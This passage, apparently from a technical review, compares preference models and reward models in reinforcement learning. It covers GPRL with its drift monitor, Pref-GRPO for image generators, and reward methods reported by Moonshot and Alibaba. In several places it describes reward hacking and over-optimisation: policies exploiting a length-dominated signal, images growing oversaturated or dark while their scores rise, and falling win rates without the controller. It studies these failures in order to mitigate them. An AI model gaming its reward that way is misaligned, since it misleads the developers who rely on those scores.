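Huang and colleagues paired their hybrid of a score and a cyclic term with a training schedule that starts with the score and gradually introduces the cyclic term. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, their best policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry model or the General Preference Model. The gain could come from the hybrid model, the schedule or both.

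### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison with longer training. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and a General Preference Model, each in 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, to the same public dataset, Skywork-Reward. They then used each model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fresh responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

The runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method now common for language models. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, eight in these runs. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

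The General Preference Model compares responses on several planes and adds up the results. The new method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), rescales the results on each plane before adding them. On each plane, it averages a response's results against the other seven responses in its group, then rescales these averages so that their standard deviation across the group is 1. If one plane mostly tracks length and its values vary widely, the rescaling stops it from dominating the total.

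GPRL also includes a drift monitor, which checks whether the differences between responses are becoming concentrated on one plane. Let $\alpha_l$ be plane $l$'s share of the total variance before rescaling, and $\alpha_l^{(0)}$ its share at the start of training. The monitor computes

$$\mathcal{D} = \sum_l \alpha_l \log\frac{\alpha_l}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If three planes start with equal shares, the drift $\mathcal{D}$ passes the threshold of 0.2 when one plane's share reaches about 64% and the other two split the rest evenly. A controller then gives the dominant plane less weight and raises the KL penalty. If the dominant share were 80%, one correction would cut that plane's weight from 1 to 0.45 and raise the other two to 1.27 each. The controller eases these adjustments once the drift falls below the threshold.

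After three passes through the prompts, the GPRL policy had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The policy trained on the reward model had 41.9%, and its answers were longer. GPRL also led on MT-Bench, by 8.33 to 7.69 out of 10, and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users, by 38.0 to 35.4 out of 100. Variants of the method show where the gain came from:

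| Training signal (8-billion-parameter judge, three passes) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.9% |
| Preference model with one plane | 44.2% |
| Preference model with two planes | 51.9% |
| Three planes, rescaled together | 52.3% |
| Three planes, without the controller | 52.8% |
| Full GPRL, three planes | 56.5% |

One plane is enough to represent a cycle of preferences, but the one-plane version scored only about 2 points higher than the reward model. Most of the gain came from adding more planes, so the ability to represent cycles explains little of it. A developer could also get several signals by training separate reward models for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and rescaling each one in the same way. Umer and colleagues did not test this, so their result is clearer evidence for using several signals than for comparing responses.

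Their theoretical argument has the same limitation. They prove that GPRL disfavours a response that gains on one plane if its weighted losses on the others are larger, but this is true of any sum of separate parts. They compare GPRL with a single score that already ranks the exploitative response higher, but a better single score might not.

Longer training shows that a policy can over-optimise a preference model too. These are the length-controlled win rates with the 8-billion-parameter preference model:

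| Passes through the prompts | Controller off | Controller on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 47.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, the win rate fell by 8 points after its peak. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it fell from 48.6% to 39.3%. These declines support Ye and colleagues' warning. The policy trained on the reward model also peaked before its third pass, so the headline gap of 14.6 points compares a policy near its best with one that was already getting worse.

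Stopping the uncontrolled run after two passes would have given 55.9%, within a point of the best controlled result. But a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. The drift monitor is useful because it needs only the preference model's own outputs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the controller. At the end of the third pass, drift in the uncontrolled run was 0.11, below the threshold at which the controller acts, yet the controlled run already scored 3.7 points higher. Drift may have briefly crossed the threshold earlier, or the runs may have differed by chance. By the fifth pass, drift had reached 0.27, so the controller was more likely to have acted by then.

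The General Preference Model gave no such protection when other algorithms used it. When SPPO and a similar method used a preference model instead of a reward model of the same size (8 billion parameters), the policies' answers were 22% and 65% longer and their length-controlled win rates were lower. GPRL's answers were 15% shorter than those of the policy trained on the reward model. When Umer and colleagues rescaled the planes together instead of separately, GPRL's answers became 32% longer. How developers turn comparisons into updates can therefore matter more than whether they use comparisons.

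### Win rates for image generators

Some kinds of over-optimisation are easy to see in generated images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that training on one reward model made images oversaturated, while training on another made them unnaturally dark even as their scores kept rising.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO rescales rewards. If four images score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tiny and possibly meaningless differences therefore produce updates as large as those from big differences. Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward.

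This effect remains with win rates, because Pref-GRPO rescales them too. A judge that ranks the four images consistently gives them win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same four advantages however similar the images are. But win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, an image that scores above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a consistent ranking has one of 1.53. Comparisons may also put similar images in the right order more often than separate scores do.

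Wang and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using the same 5,000 training prompts for every reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the images matched the details of 600 new prompts:

| Training reward | Overall | Logical reasoning | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
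| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.5 | 44.1 | 47.1 |

The gain is large, but the win rates came from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it decides. Part of the improvement could therefore come from using a better judge, especially for prompts that require logic or legible text.

The results are also hard to explain mainly by over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues rated the finished images with UnifiedReward. Images from the policy trained on UnifiedReward's scores averaged 3.14, and images from Pref-GRPO averaged 3.26. If the first policy had mainly sacrificed quality to raise its UnifiedReward score, it should have scored higher than Pref-GRPO. Pref-GRPO seems to have trained the generator more effectively by both measures.

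*ReinDriveGen* describes a better-matched test of the two driving-scene judges discussed earlier. Each was used as the reward, with all other training settings kept the same. The researchers trained the generator for 200 steps on each of five unusual scenarios, such as a vehicle rolling over. The pointwise reward led to limited improvement and sometimes caused visible artefacts, while the pairwise reward gave vehicles more plausible shapes, textures and lighting. The evidence is a set of sample images, so the size of the difference is unknown.

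A test by Alibaba's image team, which seems to point the other way, compares two kinds of label and does not involve a preference model, because both of its models score one image at a time. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one reward model trained on choices between pairs of images and another trained on ratings from 1 to 5. The sample images, again the basis for the comparison, show finer textures and fewer artefacts from the generator trained with the ratings-based model.

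Xu and colleagues credit the result to the extra information in ratings, which show how good an image is and not only which of two is better. The instructions to annotators also differed, which may explain some of the difference in results. Annotators choosing between images had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while those giving ratings judged visual quality and realism.

### What developers report using

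When a program can check an answer, developers need neither a preference model nor a reward model. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and for agent tasks with verifiable solutions. Visual tasks have their own rules. For example, when the model counts objects, the reward depends on how far its answer is from the true number. When it reads text in an image, the reward depends on how closely its transcription matches the correct one.

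For general tasks, Moonshot uses generative reward models, which produce written judgements. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and the appearance of the output. Moonshot also adds them to checkable rewards for coding and search agents, since a correct result can still be badly presented. To limit reward hacking, it uses several sets of criteria suited to different tasks.

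The earlier Kimi K2 judged its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The NVIDIA reports discussed above also describe rewards based on comparisons.

These developers present comparisons as a source of rewards, not as a way to find a Nash policy. For example, the training objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* gives each response one reward and subtracts the group's average. The difference is partly in how the method is described. If a response's reward is its win rate against the policy's other responses, the signal is the same as in Swamy and colleagues' SPO, and training is a form of self-play. SPO's guarantee would still cover only the average policy. Comparing every response with a fixed answer, as in one of NVIDIA's reports, instead trains the policy to beat that answer.

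Scores remain common for image generation. Xu and colleagues combine separate scores for faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and portrait quality, and weight them differently for different kinds of image. This training, together with a final stage that merges the specialised models, raised the generator's Elo rating in a public text-to-image arena by 78 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of contests against the earlier version.

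The practical advantages of scores described earlier also apply to images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) mentions filtering, quality thresholds and training without a reference image. Bai and colleagues chose scores partly because they take less computation in large groups and are more consistent. When they swapped the order of two images, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice for 54.7% of pairs, so using its choices directly as rewards would often push the generator in contradictory directions.
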